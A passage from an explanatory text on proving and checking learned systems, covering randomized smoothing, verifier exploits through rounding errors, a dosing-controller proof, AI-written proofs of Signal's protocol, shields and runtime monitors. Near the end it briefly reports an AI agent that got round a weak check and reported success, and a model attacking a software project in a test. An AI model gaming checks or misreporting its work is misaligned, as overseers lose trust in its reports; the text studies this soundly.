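Another kind of certificate works for networks of any size, because it only requires running them. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. Instead of using the network's label for picture x, the system adds random noise to x many times and takes the most common label:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + noise) = c )

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the most common label has probability at least p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same label to every picture within a distance

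R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

Noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily, so the votes for the two pictures can't differ by much. The formula comes from the worst possible network, the one whose vote changes fastest. That network assigns the label to everything on one side of a flat boundary and to nothing on the other. For the label to have probability p at x, the boundary must be σ Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. The vote is split equally for a picture on the boundary, and any picture closer to x than that still gets the original label.

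The developers have to estimate p. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the developers can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.988. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, R is about 0.57. In a small picture made up of 3,072 numbers, an attacker could change every number by about 0.01, or a single number by 0.57, without changing the label.

R follows from p by proof, but p is a statistical estimate. The evidence for it is unusually good because the developers generate the noise themselves, so they can make the samples independent, and the distribution can't shift between the test and real use. There is still a 5% chance that the estimate of p is too high, so developers who certify thousands of pictures usually demand much higher confidence for each one.

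The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the 3/n rule shows only that p is at least 0.9997, so R can't exceed about 3.4σ. Doubling that radius would take about a trillion copies. Increasing σ also enlarges the radius, but networks label very noisy pictures less accurately. The certificate applies only to g, so a developer who certifies the smoothed system and then deploys the original network has no guarantee.

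### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, but computers round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that the problem remains even if the verifier handles its own rounding perfectly, because the deployed network may still calculate something different from the ideal one.

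An attacker can exploit the difference between real arithmetic and a computer's arithmetic. In real arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. A computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. An attacker could build this sum into a network that behaves well when the result is 1 and gives wrong labels when it is 0. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would check only the good behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the machine's calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help unless the deployed network uses it too.

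Without an attacker, the differences are usually small, and a margin can cover them. If the hospital proves that the ideal network's dose never exceeds 9.9 units, and an engineer shows that rounding changes the dose by less than 0.1, the limit of 10 holds on the real machine. The extra ReLU that caps the dose at 10 needs no margin, because a processor that subtracts an ordinary non-negative number from 10 never returns more than 10.

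Verifying the program that runs the network would close the gap directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight tools designed for ordinary software on 912 pieces of neural network code for which they knew the right answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. One task involved the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its computed value decreases slightly between x = 15 and x = 15.000003, so a property that can be proved for the function does not hold for the code.

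The competition also has to allow for rounding. If a tool's counterexample fails to break the property by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run the network, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same problem and both get full marks.

### A dosing controller with a proof

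The hospital's requirement concerns single doses, but a drug can also build up over many doses. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit on this build-up for a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours the network takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs.

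A network verifier can't prove the limit alone, because the treatment may last for any length of time and the concentration follows exponential curves. In the model that Sirman and colleagues use, a dose D produces a concentration after time t of

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which it spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it can be written as mD, where m depends only on the patient. The network is safe if, for every concentration c from 0 to the limit L,

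c + m × (the network's dose at c) ≤ L

This condition involves one run of the network and no exponentials, because the verifier treats m as a known number. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can check it. If the limit is 20, the current concentration is 14, and each unit of drug adds at most 2, the network may give at most 3 units.

Sirman and colleagues then used the proof assistant Rocq to show that the condition keeps the patient below the limit for any number of doses. The proof is by induction, as with a loop invariant. By the time of each new dose, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the room left below the limit, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies.

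The division of labour is the most useful part of the study, because it shows how a modest fact about a network can support a strong conclusion about the system around it. The proof has several limits:

- The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and nobody evaluated how well the network treats infections.
- Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the theorem.
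- The model treats the body as a single container, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist.
- The total in the printed theorem includes only the doses the network gives, and leaves out any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. The argument would extend to that drug as long as its concentration only falls.

A network that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would also satisfy the safety condition, and the infection would go untreated.

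### Proofs about circuits

None of these proofs explains how a network arrives at its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by finding circuits, which are small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. They usually test a proposed circuit by holding the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the outputs with those of the full network on a sample of inputs, so the evidence is inductive.

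Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a proof. They require that for every input z in a region,

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

where the bars measure the distance between the two outputs. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and give it to α,β-CROWN. The forbidden output is a difference greater than δ.

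For example, suppose the proposed circuit for the small network from earlier is ReLU(x) alone, with the other ReLU fixed at 0. The circuit and the network agree exactly for x from 0 to 0.5, but differ by as much as 0.5 for x up to 1. A researcher who sampled only inputs below 0.5 would conclude that the circuit explained the whole network.

In experiments on image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could break the agreement between a network and circuits that researchers had chosen by sampling. They also proved results about how small a circuit can be. Removing parts one at a time until any further removal would break the agreement may leave a circuit larger than necessary. This is because two parts can cancel each other out, so that removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not.

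If a verified circuit's output never exceeds 9.5 units in a given region of inputs and stays within 0.3 of the full network's output there, the network's output never exceeds 9.8 in that region. Using the circuit doesn't yet reduce the computation needed for verification, since the verifier has to analyse the network and the circuit together. It could make the result easier to understand, though a circuit that matches the network everywhere also reproduces its mistakes.

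### Robust answers and right answers

Nobody can specify exactly when a picture shows a dog, so verifiers work on properties that people can specify. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives robustness and fairness as examples, with fairness meaning that a sensitive personal detail doesn't affect a decision. A robustness proof shows that the network gives slightly altered versions of one picture the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.

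Researchers partly solve this by using pictures that people have already labelled. They report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the network gives the right label and a verifier proves that no small change alters it. The competition report gives figures for classifiers that their developer trained to be verifiable. One labelled 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels in 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design had 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. Making the first network wider raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4% but lowered its certified accuracy to 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the pictures.

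Each of the 6,604 certificates behind the 66.0% is a deductive result about one picture and the pictures close to it. The claim that about 66% of future pictures will also qualify is inductive, and it fails under distribution shift like any other test result. A developer can run the verifier on each new picture, but the picture has no label, so a proof would show only that the network's answer is stable.

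Certificates are stronger when the requirement covers the whole input region and doesn't depend on a label. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties of a set of networks used in databases and video streaming, including limits on prediction errors and requirements that a larger input produce a larger output. The hospital could ask for similar proofs that the dose is always between 0 and 10 units, is never lower for a heavier patient who is otherwise the same, and never changes by more than half a unit because of a small error in a blood result. Each proof would rule out one kind of mistake for every patient in the region, but together they wouldn't show that the doses are right, because a network that gave every patient 5 units would pass all of them.

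## Checking a learned system's outputs instead of the system

People can sometimes rely on a trained model's answers without proving anything about the model, but each answer must come with evidence that a small, trusted program can check.

Suppose an untrusted program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and also supplies the numbers 4 and −5. A checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and then that

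4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any whole number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. So the answer is right even if the program that found it is full of bugs. If the program had answered 9, which also divides both numbers, it couldn't have supplied two multipliers that pass the check, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

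A certifying algorithm gives each answer along with evidence that the answer is correct, which computer scientists call a witness. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher built witnesses into LEDA, a library of algorithms, after one of its programs gave a wrong answer. The program decides whether a diagram of points and connecting lines can be redrawn without any lines crossing, and it had answered "no" for a diagram that could be. A later version supports each "no" with a pattern inside the diagram that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

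The guarantee is a kind of partial correctness, meaning that any answer the checker accepts is right, but the producer may never find one. An unreliable producer therefore takes more time, but its errors don't get through. If a model solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including a correct answer, and the checker rejects the wrong ones.

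Some answers have no short witness. A solver can show that a list of 3-SAT clauses is satisfiable just by supplying values that satisfy it, but to show that no values do, it usually supplies a log of its reasoning, which can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a problem about whole numbers with a log of about 200 terabytes.

### Code that carries its own proof

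In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to programs from strangers. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as "never write outside this block of memory". Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer derives a logical formula from the program that is true only if the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The check happens once, before the program runs, so it doesn't slow the program down.

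Necula and Peter Lee had tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and choose which network data to pass on. Their policy let a filter read the incoming data but write only to its own working memory. The policy didn't require the filter to choose the right data, so a filter that discarded everything could satisfy it.

The same division of labour between an untrusted prover and a trusted checker suits AI. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a system in which AI agents that use tools and make payments supply Lean proofs for their calls. Any model may write the proofs, but only correct ones pass. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses the same division to test AI agents. An untrusted prover, Merlin, submits a Lean proof, a program or a solver's log, and a trusted checker, Arthur,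 runs a fixed program to check it.

One of Merlin's tasks shows why people must read such a result precisely. Merlin has to find a number x that leaves given remainders when divided by several given numbers, called moduli. For each modulus m with remainder r, Lean checks an equation x = r + qm, and it checks that x is between 0 and the product of the moduli. If no two moduli share a factor, only one x can pass. But Lean doesn't check for shared factors, because the program that sets the problems is supposed to avoid them. If that program failed and produced the moduli 4 and 6, each with remainder 1, both 1 and 13 would pass, so passing wouldn't show that an answer was the only solution.

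### The falling price of proofs

AI has made proofs far cheaper than seL4's, which took about 20 person-years. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in a public benchmark of program verification, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, at an estimated few dollars per line of verified code. At $3 a line, verifying a program as long as seL4 would cost about $26,000. A kernel would probably cost more because its invariants involve all of its parts.

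Agents can also verify code that people already use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that built a new proof for a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal. Three of the library's developers had previously spent five months on their own proof. CryptoProver started from statements of what the library's main functions must do and a fixed collection of trusted facts, and it didn't change the code that runs.

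### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a larger proof about Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes agents that used a framework called AlphaProof Code to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. The work took four weeks.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents worked on a small command-line program linked with libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its protocol, rather than on the whole app. The proofs cover how two people set up a conversation and exchange messages, but not how the software generates keys. The agents analysed the compiled program for one type of Arm processor, so the proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct.

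To connect the security goals to the machine code, the team needed a formal description of the processor's instructions, its memory, and how Linux runs a program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean contain the reasoning about the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the machine code behaves as the protocol requires. These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that are assumed to be correct, which contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. That is about one assumed line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is three times the length of seL4's C code, and an error in it could make the theorems misleading.

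The theorems establish that, under stated conditions, attackers can't read or forge messages. They also establish that if an attacker steals the current keys, earlier messages remain secret, and later messages become secret again once the attacker loses access. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proofs represent the basic cryptographic operations by contracts and assumptions. If someone broke one of those operations, the theorems would remain valid but might no longer protect anyone. Most of the analysis assumes an attacker with an ordinary computer. A separate proof shows that the first exchange of keys stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer, but that proof uses a simpler, symbolic model of cryptography.

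Human review of the Signal protocol's verification concentrated on the specifications. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's account that models helped translate Signal's security goals into formal statements and that experts reviewed every one. The agents later audited the work and chose about 1% of the codebase for people to examine again. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so it is reasonable to leave most of them unread. But the agents may have overlooked a poor definition when they chose the 1%, and only the experts' own reading of the specifications protects against that.

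The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved both altered versions insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt at a proof, and it shows that the specifications were strong enough to exclude those two bugs. Both bugs were already known, though, so the test provides little information about mistakes that nobody has thought of.

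Tom's Hardware overstates the result by calling it a complete formal proof. The same article acknowledges that the proof probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that copied a user's messages. A year earlier, the verification company Cryspen, which had helped prove the core of Signal's newest cryptographic code, wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that verifying the full codebase was "still some distance away". DeepMind has since done a good part of the remaining work, but not all of it.

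### Meyer's case for provable code

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, thinks that AI-written code needs this kind of proof. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, argues that modern AI produces the most likely answer and that for many purposes this is good enough. A system that reads medical images is useful if it makes fewer mistakes than the best doctors do. But professional software has to be almost entirely correct before anyone can use it, and the errors of its parts accumulate. If a program has N modules, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability

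pᴺ

With p at 99.9%, this is 37% for 1,000 modules and less than 1% for 5,000.

The calculation assumes that errors in different modules are independent, which is doubtful. Knight and Leveson found that errors in separately written programs tend to occur together. If the same is true of modules, the chance that every module is correct is higher than pᴺ. In the extreme case where the modules are either all correct or all faulty, that chance stays at 99.9%. The formula also applies to human programmers, who can build large systems because they test and repair them. But Meyer's argument doesn't depend on the formula. Knowing that the code's author is usually right, whether the author is a person or a model, doesn't assure a developer that the code is correct for every input.

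Meyer proposes that AI should write both the code and its contracts, formal statements of what each part requires and guarantees. He calls this "vibe-contracting", after "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and accept the code a model produces. A proof tool checks the code against its contracts, and when a proof fails, people and AI correct the code or the contracts, whichever is wrong. He expects AI to be particularly useful for suggesting loop invariants, which programmers often find hard to write. He also acknowledges that models can make up false specifications as well as false code.

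### When AI drafts the specification

Suppose the hospital tells an AI model that no patient should receive more than 10 units a day. The model misinterprets this as a limit on each dose and writes a specification with that limit, a program, and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. The program would then allow a patient to receive three doses of 8 units, or 24 units in a day. A more reliable proof checker wouldn't catch the mistake, because the proof is valid and the error is in the specification.

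Trying to prove a specification exposes some of its errors but not others. If a specification demands something false, the proof can't succeed. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), an AI system resolved 597 of 600 theorems that arise in program verification, nine of them by proving the statement false. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct describes finding an error this way in 30 pages of its own mathematics, which claimed a slightly stronger privacy guarantee than the protocol provides. But a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so there is no failure to reveal the error.

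AI-written security software has already passed checks despite being wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that one program put the elements of a key derivation in the wrong order and still passed every proof obligation. It also describes an encoder that was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a case in which the agent got round a weak check and reported success. A system that keeps trying until a checker accepts its work is likely to find weaknesses in the checker, even if nothing in its training made it look for them.

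Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) accepts that a model may lose subtleties when it translates between ordinary and formal language, but considers the risk manageable. He expects people to stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications, and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Swarat Chaudhuri, who helped lead that work, opposes letting AI write both the goals and the proofs. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, he compares this to taking tests "that are self-written".

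Kleppmann's optimism is most convincing when a specification is short and many people depend on it, as with a published encryption standard, and less convincing for the thousands of business programs that each need their own specification. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how well its results carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

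People can test a specification without reading its logic. A tool could ask the hospital's pharmacist whether three doses of 8 units in one day should be allowed. The pharmacist would say no, but the specification would allow them, so the mistake would be obvious. Two models could also draft specifications separately, and a prover could search for a case where the specifications give different results. That wouldn't help if both models took "a day" to mean "a dose", so somebody who knows what the hospital wants still has to check the specification.

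### A proved component around an unproved one

The hospital can also put a short program between the dose network and the patient:

```
if dose >= 0 and dose <= 10: return dose
otherwise: return no dose and alert the pharmacist
```

This program returns a dose only after checking that the dose is in range, so proving that it never returns more than 10 units takes one step. The check also rejects negative doses and the special value "not a number", which the earlier cap did not block.

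The proof that the dose never exceeds 10 doesn't depend on how the network works, so it still holds if the hospital retrains or replaces the network. It doesn't show that the dose is right, because an unsuitable dose within the range passes the test.

A check on single outputs isn't enough when danger builds up over time. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complicated controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. The complicated controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches control to the backup if the system is about to reach a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computers can fall back on simpler control rules derived from the older 747's.

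Suppose a trained model steers a delivery trolley through the hospital at up to 2 metres per second. The brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs at most 2 metres to stop. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest fixed obstacle ten times a second. The trolley can travel up to 0.2 metres between measurements, so the monitor must brake whenever the distance is below 2.2 metres. If the distance is at least 2.2 metres, it will still be at least 2 metres at the next measurement, which leaves enough room to stop. By induction, the trolley never hits a fixed obstacle, whatever the model does.

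The proof assumes that the brakes work and that the measurements are right. If the distance comes from a laser, engineers can test the laser and allow a margin for its error. If a second trained model estimates the distance from camera images, the proof again depends on a premise about a trained model, and nobody knows how to specify that premise exactly. Simplex also needs a safe fallback. Stopping works for a trolley but not for an aircraft in flight, and a hospital can't withhold every doubtful dose from patients who need the drug.

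### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It may have to try a dangerous action to learn that the action is dangerous, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposes a proved component called a shield, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

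Software can build a shield from a safety requirement and a model of how the surroundings may respond. It starts with all the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a failure or to a state it has already removed, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the system among the remaining states, and the shield permits only those actions.

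Suppose a learner controls the valve of a 100-litre tank that must never overflow. An open valve raises the level by up to 2 litres a second, and it must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. At 95 litres the tank isn't full, but opening the valve could bring the level to 101, so the shield blocks that action.

A shield could also replace the network verifier in the vancomycin study. Before each dose, it would calculate how much the concentration could rise without exceeding the limit and reduce the dose if necessary. In the earlier example, with a largest safe dose of 3 units, the shield would cut a proposed dose of 5 units to 3. Sirman and colleagues' induction would then cover any network. The guarantee would still depend on the model of how the body absorbs the drug, and the shield would need an accurate concentration before each dose.

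### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want to extend this approach to far more capable systems. Their *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Jeannette Wing, Christian Szegedy and Stuart Russell, asks for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Because the world is uncertain, the proof may establish a bound on a probability:

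P(the specification fails, according to the world model) ≤ ε

The bound ε holds only if the world model is right. If ε is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the bound on the chance of failure in the real world is only about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from doubt about the model.

Andrew Dickson attacked this part of the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Like Fetzer, he objected that proofs can't guarantee what happens in the physical world, and he added that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need to predict its effects in a human body, and biologists can't yet simulate anything close to that. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also doubted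 that AI would become able to solve these problems before it became dangerous.

Supporters reply that a model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as long as the truth lies within that range. The trolley's monitor assumes only a top speed and a minimum braking force, and doesn't predict where the model will steer. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a system could switch to a safe mode if it observes something its world model rules out.

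The reply works for pumps, trolleys and perhaps power stations, where people know enough physics to set useful limits, but not for the DNA sequence. A range wide enough to include everything an unfamiliar sequence might do would include disastrous effects, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every sequence, including harmless ones. Proving that an AI system won't manipulate the people it talks to would raise the same problem, and nobody has an exact definition of manipulation.

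Dickson's doubt about timing looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for proofs about software. AlphaProof Code did in four weeks what would probably have taken experts years. But the 26,000 trusted lines behind that proof describe a processor that engineers designed to follow written rules. Producing proofs faster doesn't make it easier to describe the human body, which nobody designed to follow such rules.

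### Tasks that no program can check

Both approaches need a program that can tell acceptable results from unacceptable ones. No such program exists for many tasks people give to AI, such as summarising a patient's history fairly or deciding whether a company should open a new office. Developers often use an imperfect checker instead, such as a set of tests or a second trained model that grades the answers.

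An imperfect checker is least useful on the hardest problems. Suppose a model's attempt is right with probability p, the checker accepts every right answer, and it also accepts a wrong answer with probability q. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

If a checker accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, and the model is right 5% of the time, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong with the same checker. Retrying until an answer passes is harmless with a perfect checker, but with this one and a model that is rarely right, it mostly finds the checker's mistakes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong could be even higher if the model learns which wrong answers tend to pass.

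Checking the final answer also doesn't restrict what an agent does while it works. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test, the harm would have come from its actions, however good its final report was. A shield could restrict those actions if someone could write down which ones were unacceptable. Blocking all internet access is easy to specify but prevents much useful work. A rule against deceiving a project's maintainer is much closer to what people want, but no program can reliably enforce it.

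No program can check that a drug dose is the best one for a patient. The patient's recovery is some evidence that the dose was good, but it comes after the decision and doesn't show what would have happened on a different dose.

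## How unproved software wins acceptance

Almost all the software people rely on has no proof of correctness. Banks, telephone companies and airlines adopted their programs because engineers had reviewed and tested them, and kept them because they mostly worked. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare asked why this had gone so well. Twenty years earlier, computer scientists had warned that large programs would be dangerously unreliable without proofs, and Hoare's rules for reasoning about programs were part of the proposed solution.

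Software errors caused far fewer deaths than pessimists had feared. Hoare cited an analysis by Mackenzie of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, most of which involved wrong radiation doses for cancer patients. Mackenzie could count only the deaths that people had traced to a computer, so the true figure may be higher. The pessimists' warnings had seemed reasonable because, by rough estimates, professionally written programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any error could in principle cause a disaster.

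### Hoare's explanation

Hoare gave much of the credit to ordinary engineering management. Designers had to explain to experienced colleagues why their work was correct, and the colleagues could send it back.

Hoare also thought that people misunderstood testing. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had pointed out that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Hoare replied that a good test checks the method that produced the code as well as the code. When factory engineers find a faulty part, they look for the cause on the production line, because it may have spoiled other parts. Similarly, if a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, its programmers were probably careful with the parts that the tests missed. There is much less reason to think so if the program passes only after fifty repairs, even though the test results look the same.

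Fixing errors as they appear also works better than one might expect. Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites immediately and another that hardly ever bites. People use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways every day, so errors in the most-used code soon show up. In a mature system, a typical remaining error might recur once in 5,000 years. If users report 100 new errors of this kind each year, the system contains about half a million, and fixing every one reported over a thousand years would remove only a fifth.

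Programmers also built in protection against errors they hadn't found. Some systems checked their own data tables and reset suspicious entries to safe values. In one kind of embedded system, such checks increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. Losing an occasional call this way is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare wouldn't have recommended the method for air traffic control.

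Proof had a smaller, indirect role. Research on proving programs correct showed which ways of writing code were easy to reason about, and programmers adopted many of them. Compilers also began to check types, which amounts to proving a modest property of every program they accept.

Hoare's account shows that software can become reliable and win people's trust without a proof of correctness, but not that a good record is as strong a reason for trust as a proof. Half a million rare errors are harmless only while people use the system in the usual ways, and an attacker looks for unusual ways to use it. Hoare also noted that the error rate often rose sharply again with a new version. About twenty years later, Cook observed on his blog that systems had grown far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

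### Requirements and coverage in aviation

Regulators want more than a good reputation from airliner software. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them.

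Much of the work is tracing requirements to code. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones, then into code, and record the links. A reviewer should be able to pick any line of code and find the requirement it implements, or pick any requirement and find its code.

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines this as running the program to show that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome.

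Suppose an aircraft should allow reverse thrust only when at least one main wheel is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever:

```
reverse = false
if (left_wheel or right_wheel) and lever:
    reverse = true
```

A single test that allows reverse thrust executes every line. MC/DC takes four:

| Test | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
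| 1 | yes | no | yes | on |
| 2 | no | no | yes | off |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | on |
| 4 | yes | no | no | off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left wheel, tests 2 and 3 only in the right wheel, and tests 1 and 4 only in the lever. If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", a tester who tried only "yes to everything" and "no to everything" would see the right result both times, but test 1 would expose the mistake.

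A decision with N independent conditions has 2ᴺ combinations, but MC/DC can require as few as N + 1 tests. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where running every combination isn't practical. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

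Full coverage is much weaker than proof. A tester could fully cover binary search with a five-entry array and never see the midpoint overflow. Tracing code to requirements also doesn't help much when the requirements are wrong. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight control software did what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

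Meeting the objectives of DO-178C doesn't establish a failure rate, so it can't show that software meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Regulators accept the method largely because aircraft software developed this way has a good record, which is inductive evidence about the method.

### What a proof can replace

A supplement called DO-333, also from 2011, lets developers use formal proof to meet some of the objectives. A proof that code meets its detailed requirements can replace the reviews and tests that would otherwise check this. The proof method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real processor, because a proof about the code doesn't show that the code and hardware work together.

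If a proof has replaced the tests, there may be no test coverage to measure. Developers must then show, among other things, that the program contains no unexplained code and that the requirements determine the right output for every input. The hospital's dose cap would fail that last check, because "at most 10 units" doesn't determine which dose to return for each request. The developers would have to specify those doses, which would expose the problem with negative doses before anyone started a proof.

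DO-333 is optional. A developer can get approval at level A with tests and reviews alone, so regulators don't require proof before they trust software, even where a failure could destroy an aircraft.

### Full coverage from a single test

Most of the code that runs the dose network repeats a few operations:

```
for each layer:
    x = weights[layer] * x + offsets[layer]
    x = max(x, 0)
```

One patient's details are enough to execute every line and make the loop both continue and stop. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give a neural network 100% coverage. A well-trained network and one with random weights would get the same coverage, because they run the same code with different numbers.

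Testers could instead require every ReLU to be on in one test and off in another, but that can be almost as uninformative. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both ReLUs are off when x is 0 and on when x is 1, so two tests meet the requirement. The output is 0 in both tests but reaches 0.5 halfway between them. If the limit is 0.4, the tests have missed the violation.

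Tracing code to requirements also fails for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. Developers can still apply DO-178C to the code that runs the network. They would learn that the processor calculates the trained function correctly, but not whether the function gives suitable doses.

Some of Hoare's other explanations apply to systems that learn better than others do. Colleagues can review the training data and the choice of model, but they can't read the weights as they would read code. A built-in safeguard, such as a limit on the output, works as well for a network as for a written program. Fixing errors one at a time is harder, because developers usually have to change the data and retrain, which may alter the network's answers for other patients. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), changing a model after seeing its test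 results may also invalidate the test data, so that developers need a new, independent set.

### Learning assurance

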